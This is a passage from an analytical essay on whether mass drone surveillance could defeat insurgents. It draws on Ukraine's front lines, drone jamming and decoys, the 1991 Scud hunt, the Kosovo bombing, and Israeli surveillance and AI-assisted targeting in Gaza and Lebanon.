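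The corps also kept the operation out of the news for months. According to h.ua, which misdates the offensive to 2025, the corps asked Western analysts who map the war to stop publishing changes near Lyman, and they agreed. One of them, the Frenchman Clément Molin, had already seen the line move on satellite images in June. Yet h.ua claims that Russia's high command learned of the offensive only in late summer. If so, a lack of sensors was probably not the cause, because the Russian units under attack must have known. Lee describes Russian commanders who face impossible deadlines and lie to their superiors about how far they have advanced, so false reports may have misled the high command despite its sensors.

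### Is the battlefield transparent?

Many analysts conclude from the war that the battlefield has become transparent, and Watling argues this most carefully. Networks of drones, satellites and other sensors let a defender see an attacking force assemble, so surprise is difficult. Because both sides have precise long-range weapons at every level, a force that gathers in one place loses vehicles before it arrives, perhaps starting with the mine-clearing machines it needs most. The survivors then depend on supply trucks, which are easier to hit than soldiers in cover, so the attack loses momentum and the defender has time to recover.

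The opposing view is associated with Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University. He has argued for two decades that armies can survive very lethal weapons if they disperse, use cover and concealment, and suppress the enemy's fire while they move. In this view, drones make mistakes more dangerous and slow everything down, but do not change the basic problem that soldiers have faced since the First World War. CNAS (2023) took a similar view after Ukraine's offensive failed that summer, blaming the failure on layered Russian defences, poorly coordinated attacks and late Western deliveries as well as drones. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) called the effect of drones evolutionary.

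Both CNAS judgements are old by the standards of this war. The 2024 study covers events up to September 2023, when there were far fewer drones and the disputed ground was narrow. The events of 2025 and 2026 are a much harder test of Biddle's argument, and they support parts of each view. Large groups of soldiers and vehicles usually cannot approach the front unseen, as the transparent-battlefield view holds, but individuals and pairs often can. ISW therefore calls the battlefield "partially transparent".

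The two offensives of 2026 also suggest that suppressing the enemy matters most among Biddle's methods. Russian soldiers dispersed and used cover, but their advance still became very slow and brought enormous losses. The Ukrainians at Lyman did the same but first spent months disabling the Russian drone crews, and they got through. Other differences may have contributed, including better planning and Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network in February. Even so, it seems that dispersal and cover keep some people alive, but an army must also suppress the enemy's drones to take ground.

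Watling saw some Ukrainian units turning this into a routine in 2025. They survey the area from which enemy drones and artillery operate, isolate a sector from resupply, wear down and suppress its defenders, and only then send infantry to clear it. Each operation takes five to ten days. In March 2026, a Ukrainian counterattack in the south got armoured vehicles 19 km behind the previously observed Russian positions, which ISW says was categorically impossible in 2025.

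Whether the offensive marks a return of manoeuvre warfare depends partly on how the term is defined. *Operation Vivaldi* (Revishvili, 2026) treats the offensive as proof that manoeuvre remains possible with careful planning and secrecy. Meduza finds "not even a hint" of it and sees the same pace and methods as in other recent operations. If manoeuvre means pushing a large force through a gap before the enemy can react, Meduza has the better case. In two earlier Ukrainian attacks that gained about 10 km, Russian reserves arrived before the Ukrainians could consolidate.

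### From soldiers to insurgents

An insurgent would be worse off than a soldier in Ukraine in several ways. Soldiers who infiltrate enemy lines there have commanders who follow them on drone video and guide them "literally like pieces in a video game", in Meduza's words. They also have artillery and drones to attack the people searching for them, and factories to replace what they lose. Russia and Ukraine make and destroy several million drones a year, according to Ifri. Rebels can buy drones too, and *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* (Peterson, 2026) notes that tactics from Ukraine have already appeared in Myanmar, Colombia and Mexico. But few rebel groups could destroy 12,000 enemy drones in one small sector, as Ukraine says it did.

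Most rebel groups could not replace their casualties either. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau estimates that in 2025 Russia had more than 25,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded each month and mobilised 30,000 to 35,000. A rebel army of 60,000 losing people at that rate, without replacements, would have no soldiers left in about ten weeks.

In other ways the insurgent has an advantage over a soldier at the front, who cannot pass as a civilian. Suppose 95 per cent of the people in the kill zone are soldiers, and a drone crew attacks 90 per cent of the soldiers it sees and half of the civilians. Ignoring any confusion between the two armies, 97 per cent of the people it attacks are soldiers. In the earlier example of a city with 2,000 fighters among a million people, about one in 280 of the people the same crew attacked would be a fighter. Success in the kill zone is therefore almost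 no evidence that drones could pick out insurgents in a city.

This protection depends on the state caring about the difference between civilians and fighters. In the Kherson region, Russian forces deliberately attack civilians with small drones. UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians*, citing ISW, calls this a "human safari". A government willing to do that to its own population could make whole districts as deadly as the front, though it might drive more people to join the rebels.

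A state fighting guerrillas would also have far more ground to cover. A belt 20 km deep on each side of Ukraine's 1,200 km front has an area of 48,000 km². Myanmar is about 14 times as large, and a guerrilla war has no front line to show where the enemy is likely to be. The state would probably have to choose a few districts to watch this closely.

If it chose well, rebels there would probably lose open control of their territory. Even the Ukrainian army, with all its support, holds much of the front with hidden soldiers who avoid fighting the Russians who pass them. Lee asks how much these soldiers really hold the ground. They can observe it and call in drones, but they cannot govern it.

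Surviving under constant observation may depend on having somewhere to recover. Lee cites a study that found that soldiers who spend more than 40 days in the most forward positions stop caring much about their own survival. Those who get out often need a month or more of rehabilitation in a rear area that most enemy drones do not reach. Under nationwide surveillance, an insurgent would have no such area except across a border or at home among civilians.

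## Jamming and decoys in recent wars

Besides hiding from a drone, an army can jam the radio signals the drone depends on or set out decoys to draw its surveillance and fire. The Countermeasures premise requires all of these methods to fail. In recent wars, each has worked for a while against some kinds of drone, and the reasons it stopped working matter as much as its successes.

### What a jammer attacks

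A jammer drowns out a radio signal by transmitting a stronger one. Most drones rely on up to three radio signals: a control link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone, a video link that carries the picture back, and satellite navigation signals that the drone uses to determine its position.

Even a weak jammer can cut a drone's control link near the target, though it protects only a small area, because in the open a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 km from a target, and a jammer beside the target has the same power as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 1 km from the target, it is 9 km from the pilot, so it receives the jamming 81 times as strongly as the commands. At 500 metres, the jamming is 361 times as strong.

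Distance helps a jammer less against the video link, because the receiver is next to the pilot, and the drone and the jammer are about equally far from it when the drone reaches its target. Satellite navigation is much easier to disrupt. The satellites are about 20,000 km away, so a transmitter 10 km from the drone can match their signal there with roughly one four-millionth of the power, ignoring differences between antennas. An army can also spoof the drone by broadcasting false signals that make it miscalculate its position. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent (about one hit per 17 shells) during Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

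The same arithmetic applies to surveillance drones. An FPV drone has to fly right up to its target, but a large surveillance drone can watch from 5 km up, where jamming is only 1/2,500 as strong as it is 100 metres from the jammer. Jamming has brought down many attack drones in Ukraine, but that is weak evidence that an armed group could jam a surveillance fleet at high altitude.

### From radio control to onboard guidance

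In spring 2022 Ukrainian crews mostly used small commercial drones to find Russian columns. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers. FPV attack drones arrived in large numbers in early 2023, and during that year jammers shrank to devices of 1 to 30 kg that a vehicle or a soldier could carry, according to Kostiuk and colleagues.

Drone makers then changed frequencies. Drones mainly used two radio bands in 2023 but spread over a much wider range in the next two years, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. A jammer that spreads the same power over ten times as many frequencies puts only a tenth of it into each. Neither army could easily make enough jammers to cover the whole range, and Molloy found that gaps remained along the front. Some newer links also hop rapidly between frequencies, so a jammer that blocks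 one frequency interrupts the signal only briefly.

Jammers and radio direction finders don't work against fibre-optic drones, because the drones' commands and video travel as light along a glass fibre instead of by radio. The drone carries the spool and unreels the fibre as it flies, because a cable dragged from the ground would snap at the first snag.

Fibre-optic drones are a countermeasure to jamming. A Ukrainian radio specialist first documented Russian ones at the front on 7 March 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukraine had copied them within a week. A Ukrainian manufacturer told her that his company had already built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The drones became common only after factories learned to make cheap fibre in quantity, and Kostiuk and colleagues date Russia's rise in production to November 2024.

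Fibre-optic drones also make physical cover less protective. A radio-controlled drone tends to lose its signal behind a hill or inside a building, while a fibre-optic drone can fly down a corridor and into a basement. People in a cellar still can't be seen from above, but the enemy can now reach them if it suspects the building.

Fibre-optic drones have serious drawbacks, however. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries a smaller explosive charge, and the fibre can catch on trees or break in a sharp turn. Iaroslav Kalinin, who runs a Ukrainian electronic warfare company, told European Security & Defence in May 2025 that only about one pilot in ten could fly them well. His company works on ways to counter radio drones, so he has a commercial interest in their survival, but Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, also reports that several pilots he met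 resisted using fibre-optic drones. The technology has since improved. Kalinin put the maximum range at about 15 km, while in January 2026 Molloy gave a typical range of 15 to 25 km, with reports of 40 km or more.

Onboard terminal guidance is another way to counter jamming. A pilot flies the drone towards a target by radio and marks the target on the screen. A small computer then finds the same pattern in each video frame and steers to keep it in view over the last few hundred metres, where a jammer beside the target is strongest. Simple versions only track contrast and cannot identify the object. Others use trained software that can distinguish types of vehicle.

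Reports conflict on how well aiming software works. Kostiuk and colleagues write that even modest aiming software raised hit rates in 2024 compared with manual control. In August 2025, a Ukrainian officer told Watling that his pilots would never use it while they still had video, because it greatly reduced their effectiveness against most targets. Both accounts could be true if the software is better than a pilot who has lost video but worse than a good pilot who still has it. Watling's sources found it most useful against objects with regular outlines, such as antennas and air defence vehicles. A person moving through undergrowth has a much less regular outline.

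### How many drones get through

RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept his own records during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. The team hit its target in 43 per cent of sorties, or 20 to 30 per cent counting missions it had to cancel. Russian jamming brought down 31 per cent of the drones, and unannounced Ukrainian jamming another 3 per cent.

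Without jamming, and with everything else unchanged, the team would have hit its target in about 65 per cent of sorties (43 of the 66 in every hundred that were not lost to jamming). Jamming was the largest single cause of failure, but about a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off, and in roughly a tenth of sorties the drone arrived but its charge did not explode.

An attacker can compensate for these losses by sending more drones, but this helps less when an active jammer stops them all. If every sortie had the average 43 per cent chance of a hit, independent of the others, four drones would hit the target at least once 89 per cent of the time. If jamming is instead present on 34 per cent of occasions and defeats every drone when it is, the chance falls to 65 per cent, and a fifth drone adds almost nothing. When jamming is present, the attacker has to wait,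 destroy the jammer or use a drone that needs no radio.

Jajcay's figures come from one team, and the Australian Army Research Centre warns against generalising from such partial experience. They also predate the widespread use of fibre-optic drones. Still, they contradict Kostiuk and colleagues' statement that the fibre-optic drone made the electronic warfare race obsolete in 2024. Elsewhere in the same study, Kostiuk and colleagues call electronic warfare essential to survival. Kalinin put the ratio at about one fibre-optic drone for every ten radio-controlled ones in 2025.

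Drones remain dangerous despite their low success rates. Ukraine averaged more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy, so a success rate of 20 per cent would mean about 40,000 hits a month. Watling noticed that Ukrainian pilots could see far more targets than they could hit. Jamming had weakened the army's strikes much more than its surveillance.

Long-range drones show a similar pattern. A RUSI report summarised by Euromaidan Press (2025) found that Russia shoots down the vast majority of Ukraine's by concentrating its defences around selected sites. Only about 10 per cent reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Molloy reports that Ukraine stopped 92 per cent of Russia's Shahed-type drones in May 2026. The few that get through can still set fire to a refinery, because it is large, flammable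 and fixed in place, but a guerrilla group has few targets like that.

### What onboard autonomy leaves open

A drone that steers itself doesn't need a control link, but it still needs a sensor, which bad weather can blind and a decoy can mislead. On the battlefield, the sensor is now probably a better target than the radio link.

A surveillance drone still has to report what it finds, and a sighting that waits until it lands may be hours old. A fleet of 116,000 drones over Myanmar could not report by cable. Letting each drone attack whatever it finds would remove the need to report. In May 2025 Ukraine's digital minister announced that AI-guided FPV drones, released from a larger carrier drone, could select targets themselves at a distance of about 300 km. That may work against aircraft or fuel tanks. Against guerrillas among civilians, a small onboard computer would decide whom to attack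 without access to phone records or an analyst, and people it mistook for guerrillas would be killed.

Autonomy also doesn't protect a drone from being hit. According to Molloy, Ukrainian soldiers first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, which cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each. Kalinin described one that shot down a Forpost, a large Russian surveillance drone, four or five kilometres up. Cheap interceptors could therefore threaten drones that are hard to jam.

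Interceptor pilots need a radar to direct them towards a small aircraft several kilometres up, and Molloy's interviewees and Kalinin both regard finding the target as the main problem. An armed group might be able to buy interceptors, but a radar network is more expensive, and its transmissions reveal its position. A large surveillance drone costs far more than an interceptor, so even occasional interceptions could be expensive for a state. They would do much less damage to a fleet of thousands of cheap drones.

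### The hunt for Scud launchers

The best-known failure to find hidden weapons from the air was in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks that hid before and after each launch. Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Their crews reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. The US Department of Defense later cited an Air Force survey which found that most, and possibly all, of these were decoys, other vehicles, or objects that looked like launchers to a sensor.

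Aircrews often knew where to look. PBS quotes the survey's finding that patrolling crews saw 42 launches but could find the target well enough to attack in only eight cases, or 19 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* explains that a launcher could drive five miles in ten minutes, which gave the pilots 78 square miles to search. After the war, UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

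These results are weaker evidence about drones than they may seem, because two Reapers with Gorgon Stare could now continuously watch the whole search area of 78 square miles (about 200 km²). If they were already overhead at the moment of launch, they could follow the truck to its hiding place, and a decoy parked elsewhere would make no difference. Arriving even ten minutes later would leave them with much the same problem as the pilots had in 1991.

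The hunt may also have reduced the number of launches. Iraq launched an average of five missiles a day in the first ten days and one a day in the remaining 33, a drop that the US Department of Defense (1996) credits to the intensity of the search. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, so the timing does not prove that the search caused the drop. But the explanation is plausible, because a crew that spends most of its time hiding has less time to prepare a launch. The launcher force survived, but hiding probably prevented most of the attacks it could have made.

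### Claimed and confirmed kills in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to drive its forces out of Kosovo. Immediately afterwards, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave high figures for the equipment destroyed, as Democracy Now! recounts. NATO investigators then visited the sites, and in September General Wesley Clark published lower figures. The investigators had found far fewer wrecks than even he reported.

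| Equipment | First claim | NATO assessment, September 1999 | Wrecks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 14, plus 12 self-propelled guns |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 12 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

The tank and personnel carrier figures in the last two columns come from a British ministerial answer in Hansard (2000). The figure of 20 artillery pieces comes from a draft report leaked to *Newsweek*, and that draft counted 18 personnel carriers rather than 12. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that the draft recorded only 58 successful strikes, compared with NATO's 744.

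In the Air Force's defense, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* reasonably points out that the leaked document was a working draft of one part of the study and covered only equipment still in Kosovo. The Serbs could have towed damaged vehicles away for repair or spare parts, so a count of wrecks is a minimum. Serbian figures were no more reliable. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* reports an interview in which the Serbian commander in Kosovo admitted to losing seven tanks, but NATO had found 14 destroyed.

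Decoys account for less of the gap than is often assumed. The Independent gives NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes based on several sources. They classed 19 as duplicate reports and 60 as impossible to confirm. Only nine, or 5 per cent, were known hits on decoys, about half the number of duplicates, though some of the unconfirmed strikes may have hit decoys too.

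Decoys worked best when NATO was slow. A Yugoslav official told The Independent that crews fired their missiles and then replaced the batteries with mock-ups. By the time NATO had studied the photographs and sent an aircraft, the real battery had gone. A drone that stayed overhead would have filmed the swap. Civilian traffic was harder for NATO to deal with. A NATO pilot in the campaign wrote for NDU Press (2019) that Serbian forces drove from village to village in civilian vehicles, which he was not allowed to attack, to expel the inhabitants.

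Hiding and deception saved the Yugoslav army's equipment in Kosovo, and most of the army there survived. Yugoslavia still agreed to withdraw in June 1999, losing the territory, after NATO had also bombed bridges, power stations and factories and Russia had withdrawn its diplomatic support.

Constant video has reduced but not removed this kind of uncertainty. According to Watling, Ukrainian intelligence analysts who reviewed drone strikes on Russian artillery concluded that only about half as many guns had been destroyed as publicly claimed. Crews had recovered and repaired many of the damaged guns.

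### Dummies and decoy drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use dummy equipment. Ukrainian officials said in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Nobody outside Russia can easily check this claim, and an army has good reason to exaggerate how often its decoys work, if only to make the enemy doubt that the targets it sees are real.

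Russia also uses aerial decoys. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) describes attacks that begin with hundreds of drones, including Gerberas, cheap decoys that probe Ukraine's air defences and use up their ammunition before the cruise and ballistic missiles arrive. Ukraine's F-16 fighters alone have shot down well over 2,500 Gerberas and armed Geran drones, using up missiles and flying hours at a rate that RUSI calls unsustainable. Pilots now use cannon and cheap rockets where they can, and mobile teams with guns and interceptor drones do most of the intercepting.

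The value of a decoy depends on what the enemy spends on it. If a decoy costs D and on average draws n weapons that cost W each, it pays for itself when

n × W > D

As weapons get cheaper, the decoys used against them have to get cheaper too. Against million-dollar cruise missiles, $1,000 dummies need to attract only one missile for every thousand dummies to be worth their cost. Against FPV drones, which cost about $500 a sortie according to Jajcay, each dummy has to attract more than two. Cheaper weapons have also hurt decoy drones. A $10,000 decoy drone is worth sending to draw a missile that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but not to draw a $3,000 interceptor.

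A decoy can still be worthwhile if the enemy is short of weapons at that moment, or if it saves something valuable nearby. It also takes up analysts' time, which was scarce when they had to study every photograph. AI reduces the time they need to spend on images, so decoys are less valuable even if they occasionally fool the software.

Combining several kinds of sensor can expose simple decoys. A painted wooden launcher may look real on an ordinary camera, but it doesn't warm up like an engine, reflect radar like steel or transmit like a crew with a radio. Suppose an army is looking for 10 real tanks among 40 dummies, and each sensor identifies 90 per cent of the tanks and 50 per cent of the dummies as real. With one sensor, the army attacks 9 tanks and 20 dummies. If it attacks only targets that three sensors all identify as real, and the sensors' errors are independent, it attacks about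 7 tanks and 5 dummies. The share of attacks aimed at tanks rises from 31 to 59 per cent.

The stricter test also misses more real tanks, because a cold tank under a net may not register as a tank on any of the sensors. Better decoys reduce the benefit of extra sensors, though they cost more. Combining sensors doesn't help if the army cannot point them at the same object before it moves.

### Who gains from countermeasures

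Nearly all of this evidence concerns states, which have air defences and factories that most armed groups lack. In Kosovo, Yugoslav air defences kept NATO's pilots so high that they had trouble recognising decoys.

Jamming often hurts the weaker side more. A jammer disrupts both friendly and hostile drones on the same frequencies, and Jajcay's team sometimes couldn't fly for hours while its own army's jammers were running. An army that can't fly its small drones still has artillery, aircraft and drones that fly too high for small jammers to affect. A rebel group's small drones may be its only air force, and Myanmar's army has used jamming against rebels who relied on them. Jammers are also easy to detect because they have to transmit. A drone operator told Molloy that his unit often sent one drone to destroy the enemy's jamming station before sending the others.

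Fibre-optic drones favour the weaker side more, since they get past a state's jammers without needing a rival network of transmitters. Hezbollah has used them against Israeli forces. These drones make it easier for a group to attack soldiers and vehicles, but they do not stop a surveillance drone from watching the people who launch them.

Almost anyone can afford decoys, but guerrillas seldom own equipment worth copying. Most of the false targets around them are civilians with cars and phones, just as many of the false targets in Iraq's desert were other vehicles.

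## Gaza and Lebanon under Israeli surveillance

Gaza and Lebanon are the closest the claim has come to a real test. Israel is a rich state that has watched both places with drones for years, and it also uses intercepted communications, informers and software that suggests targets. Its opponents are Hamas, the Islamist movement that took control of Gaza in 2007, and Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement that became Lebanon's strongest armed group. Both hide among civilians and underground. Gaza covers only about 365 km², so four Reapers with Gorgon Stare could keep all of it in view, while Myanmar would need 6,800.

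Both groups are much stronger than most rebels, so a weaker group might not survive the same attacks. Israel also bombed, besieged and invaded, which makes the effect of surveillance hard to isolate.

### How the Gaza barrier failed

Before the war, Israel routinely watched every inch of Gaza with drones, satellites and balloons, and all of Gaza's communications passed through Israel, according to New Lines Magazine. The border had a 65 km barrier with cameras, radar, remote-controlled machine guns and an underground wall to block tunnels. Israel finished a billion-dollar upgrade of the barrier in 2021.

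Hamas began its attack on 7 October 2023 by targeting Israel's sensors, in what its own videos called the "blinding plan". PBS's *Failure at the Fence* describes how small drones dropped explosives on surveillance towers and gun stations during a rocket barrage. Snipers shot at cameras, and the attackers jammed communications from the army's local headquarters, according to the Middle East Institute. PBS found that three of the seven surveillance balloons were already out of service, while Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that there were only three and that none was working. The army's own inquiry, as summarised by JNS, found that some 5,500 people came through 114 breaches, with the help of 57 drones. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

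The attack also cut the single control system that the whole sector relied on. Dany Tirza, a former head of the army's fence administration, told PBS that helicopters arrived but could not shoot, because nobody on the ground could tell them who was who. He said the army had built the fence to stop one, two or three intruders. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* reports that few soldiers stood behind it, partly because commanders trusted the technology.

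A fleet of autonomous drones would be harder to blind than the towers, which stood at fixed points that Hamas had marked on its maps. Drones move, and a well-designed fleet would not depend on one control room. But the fleet would still have struggled, as the helicopter crews did, to tell attackers from soldiers and residents.

The damaged sensors explain why the army responded slowly, but not why the attack surprised it. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan in 2022, and Hamas had posted training videos online. Lookouts had reported unusual movements near the border, and hours before the attack the army detected hundreds of militants activating Israeli SIM cards. Israel National News reports that an expert committee appointed by the army concluded that the army had high-quality information that could have led to an alert if analysts had handled it professionally. The analysts believed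 that Hamas did not want a war, and Hamas encouraged this belief by sending reassuring messages on channels it knew Israel was tapping.

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios a year earlier, according to JNS. Software could monitor all of them and compare the traffic with the SIM cards, which might have helped. But a model trained on the same intercepts might also have wrongly predicted that Hamas was bluffing. Israel could see the people preparing the attack and knew they were fighters, but it misjudged their intentions, which cameras cannot show.

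### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's bombing of Gaza began the same day. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024), a journalist for the Israeli magazine +972, described a system that combined surveillance data to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war told him that the system marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had entered his family's home, so that the air force could bomb it.

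The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, rather than people. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that it works by collecting every piece of intelligence that connects a militant with a place, such as satellite images, phone locations and informers' accounts. A building that keeps appearing in this intelligence becomes a candidate target, and it may well be the militant's home. No comparable error rate for the Gospel has become public.

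The army rejects much of this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Washington Times (2024) quotes a statement that the army uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. According to the AI Incident Database, the army had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

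Elliott, a war crimes researcher, points out that both accounts describe software that collects information and a person who approves the target. The army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. It announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied that not every strike needs a lawyer's review and that anonymous sources may be biased. The army could also have checked some targets before the war, because they were known sites. Even so, the checks were quite likely hurried at that pace, whatever share of the targets came from Lavender.

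Taken at face value, a 10 per cent error rate is impressive, because it would mean only about 3,700 wrong names among roughly 2.2 million people, a false positive rate below 0.2 per cent. The share of correct names could be this high partly because fighters were common in Gaza. Israel put Hamas's pre-war strength at 35,000, or 1.6 per cent of the population, which is eight times the share in the earlier example of a city with 2,000 fighters.

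But the rate depends on who counts as a fighter. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, and that the army rarely examined the underlying data. They also alleged, in Elliott's summary, that Unit 8200 loosened the search criteria in the first weeks, which lengthens the list without any change in the number of fighters. According to Common Dreams, one source attributed most of the mistakes to phones that had passed to someone else, which more data from the same phone would not have corrected.

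Recognition errors probably caused only a small part of the civilian deaths. According to Dawn, two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Suppose an army bombs 100 marked men at home, ten of them wrongly marked, and each strike kills five other people. It kills 90 operatives and 510 others. With perfect recognition it would bomb only the 90 operatives, but bombing them at home would still kill 450 others, only 12 per cent fewer.

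Abraham's sources said that Israel bombed the men's homes because it was easier to find them there than during military activity. If so, Israel knew who many of Hamas's fighters were and where they slept, but often could not find them while they were fighting.

### The search for hostages

The hostages are a separate test of concealment, because Israel was looking for particular people whose names and photographs it had. It also had detailed data on everyone around them. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes files that the army apparently published by mistake in 2024, which recorded people's movements through the territory and listed the largest families in each block.

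Foreign aircraft joined Israel's drones in the search for hostages. The United States flew unarmed Reapers over Gaza from late 2023. Britain flew more than 500 surveillance missions between December 2023 and March 2025, according to the charity Action on Armed Violence, or about one a day. There were 255 people to find, living or dead, including two civilians and the bodies of two soldiers whom Hamas already held before the attack. The last of them left Gaza in January 2026.

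| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Released alive, nearly all under agreements | 160 |
| Rescued alive by force | 8 |
| Bodies handed over under agreements | 35 |
| Bodies recovered by the army | 52 |

Israeli forces rescued eight hostages alive, fewer than 5 per cent of those who returned alive. At least six of the eight were in flats, where informers and neighbours can notice unusual activity, and the army found one alone in a tunnel. Troops often recovered the bodies of dead hostages only after occupying the area and questioning prisoners.

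These figures overstate how well concealment worked, because finding a hostage did not guarantee a rescue. Captors shot six hostages in a tunnel in Rafah in August 2024 when soldiers were operating nearby, and the army avoided some areas for fear of causing such killings. The army may have located hostages it could not rescue. Hostages are also easier to hide than fighters, since they never have to come out and attack.

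The case of Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, better shows how well a fighter can hide. Israel wanted him more than anyone else and had no reason to hold back if it found him away from hostages. Yet he survived for a year, without surveillance locating him, in a territory that a person can cross on foot in a few hours. By October 2024, ground troops had made much of Rafah unsafe for him. A patrol there ran into him by chance, without knowing who he was, and a small drone then found him sitting wounded in a ruined building.

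Tunnels made this possible. In early 2024, Israeli officials estimated their total length at between 560 and 720 km, or roughly 1.5 to 2 km for each square kilometre of Gaza. In October 2025, after two years of war, Israel's defence minister said that 60 per cent of the tunnels still existed. A drone can watch a known entrance, but it cannot follow someone through a tunnel from one house to another half a kilometre away.

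### Hamas after three years of war

Hamas lost most of its senior leaders and much of its army. Israeli officials estimated in July 2026 that it had 25,000 fighters, down from 35,000 before the war, and that its elite force had halved to about 2,500, according to The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY ESTIMATE*. By November, an Israeli assessment put its strength at 30,000 armed members and 50,000 civilian administrators, as The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS REBUILDING* reports. These numbers call for caution because, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas threat exaggerated to impact elections, push for new invasion?*, officials who wanted a new offensive had leaked reports of a Hamas comeback, although some of those reports were true.

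It is also unclear how many fighters Hamas replaced. The army said in January 2025 that it had killed nearly 20,000. If so, Hamas must have recruited at least 10,000 people to have a force of 25,000. The US secretary of state said that month that Hamas had recruited almost as many people as it had lost. But The Guardian, +972 and Local Call later reported that, in May 2025, an internal army database listed by name only about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead. With losses that low, Hamas would have needed hardly any recruits to reach 25,000.

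The same uncertainty affects the civilian share of the dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 47,000 deaths in January 2025 and 53,000 that May. The army's public claim implies that 57 per cent of the dead were civilians, and the database implies 83 per cent. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the database would miss fighters nobody could name. The ministry's count passed 70,000 before the end of 2025. UN satellite analysts found damage to about four-fifths of Gaza's buildings. A UN-backed panel confirmed famine in part of the territory in August 2025, after Israel had blocked or restricted food for months.

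Hamas therefore survived, but surveillance was only one part of the campaign against it. The Israeli army took ground with infantry, bombs and bulldozers, and occupied about half of Gaza by the ceasefire of October 2025. Surveillance supplied many of the targets and helped to kill commanders, but it could not have emptied neighbourhoods or destroyed tunnels by itself. A government fighting rebels in its own cities would also have to consider how much of its tax base and workforce would remain after a campaign like this one.

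Surveillance stopped Hamas from governing Gaza openly only while Israeli strikes were likely to follow. During the war, Hamas's police worked largely undercover because they feared Israeli airstrikes, according to a Ynet report relayed by The Yeshiva World. They have since resumed open patrols. The same report lists 22 of Gaza's 25 municipalities and all 17 Hamas ministries as working again, with officials inspecting vehicles and collecting taxes. Israel could still watch these people after the ceasefire, but it bombed them much less often.

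Politics also helped Hamas stay in power. Crissy and Halabi (2026) recount in *Hamas survived Israel's military assault* that Yoav Gallant, then Israel's defence minister, warned the cabinet in March 2024 that Hamas would not fall unless someone else was ready to govern. The cabinet never agreed on who that should be. Even complete surveillance of Gaza would not have settled that question.

Hamas has not won: it holds less territory than before the war, and in July 2026 it dissolved its governing body but kept its military wing, according to Arab News' *Will Hamas concessions amount to a genuine transfer of power in Gaza?* (2026). *Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* (2026) reports that Hamas also accepted an American-backed plan to hand over its weapons and repeated that commitment on 30 November. If Hamas does disarm, it will do so under a deal that also requires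 Israel to withdraw, and tens of thousands of its members will still be alive.

### The penetration of Hezbollah in 2024

Lebanon in 2024 is the best evidence for the claim. Hezbollah had been firing at Israel since the day after Hamas's attack. Its leaders suspected Israel was tracking members through their mobile phones, so they issued thousands of pagers, which receive messages without revealing their location. Israeli intelligence had secretly made the pagers with explosives inside. It detonated them on 17 September 2024 and blew up Hezbollah's walkie-talkies the next day. The blasts killed about 40 people, including children, and wounded some 3,000.

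Israel then killed Hezbollah's leadership. An airstrike on 20 September hit a meeting of commanders from the Radwan Force, the group's elite unit. A week later, bombs killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the movement for 32 years, in a bunker under Beirut's southern suburbs. His expected successor died in another bunker within days. In the 34-day war of 2006, Israel had killed none of the group's top leaders. Hezbollah was much better armed in 2024, so Israel's greater success came mainly from better intelligence.

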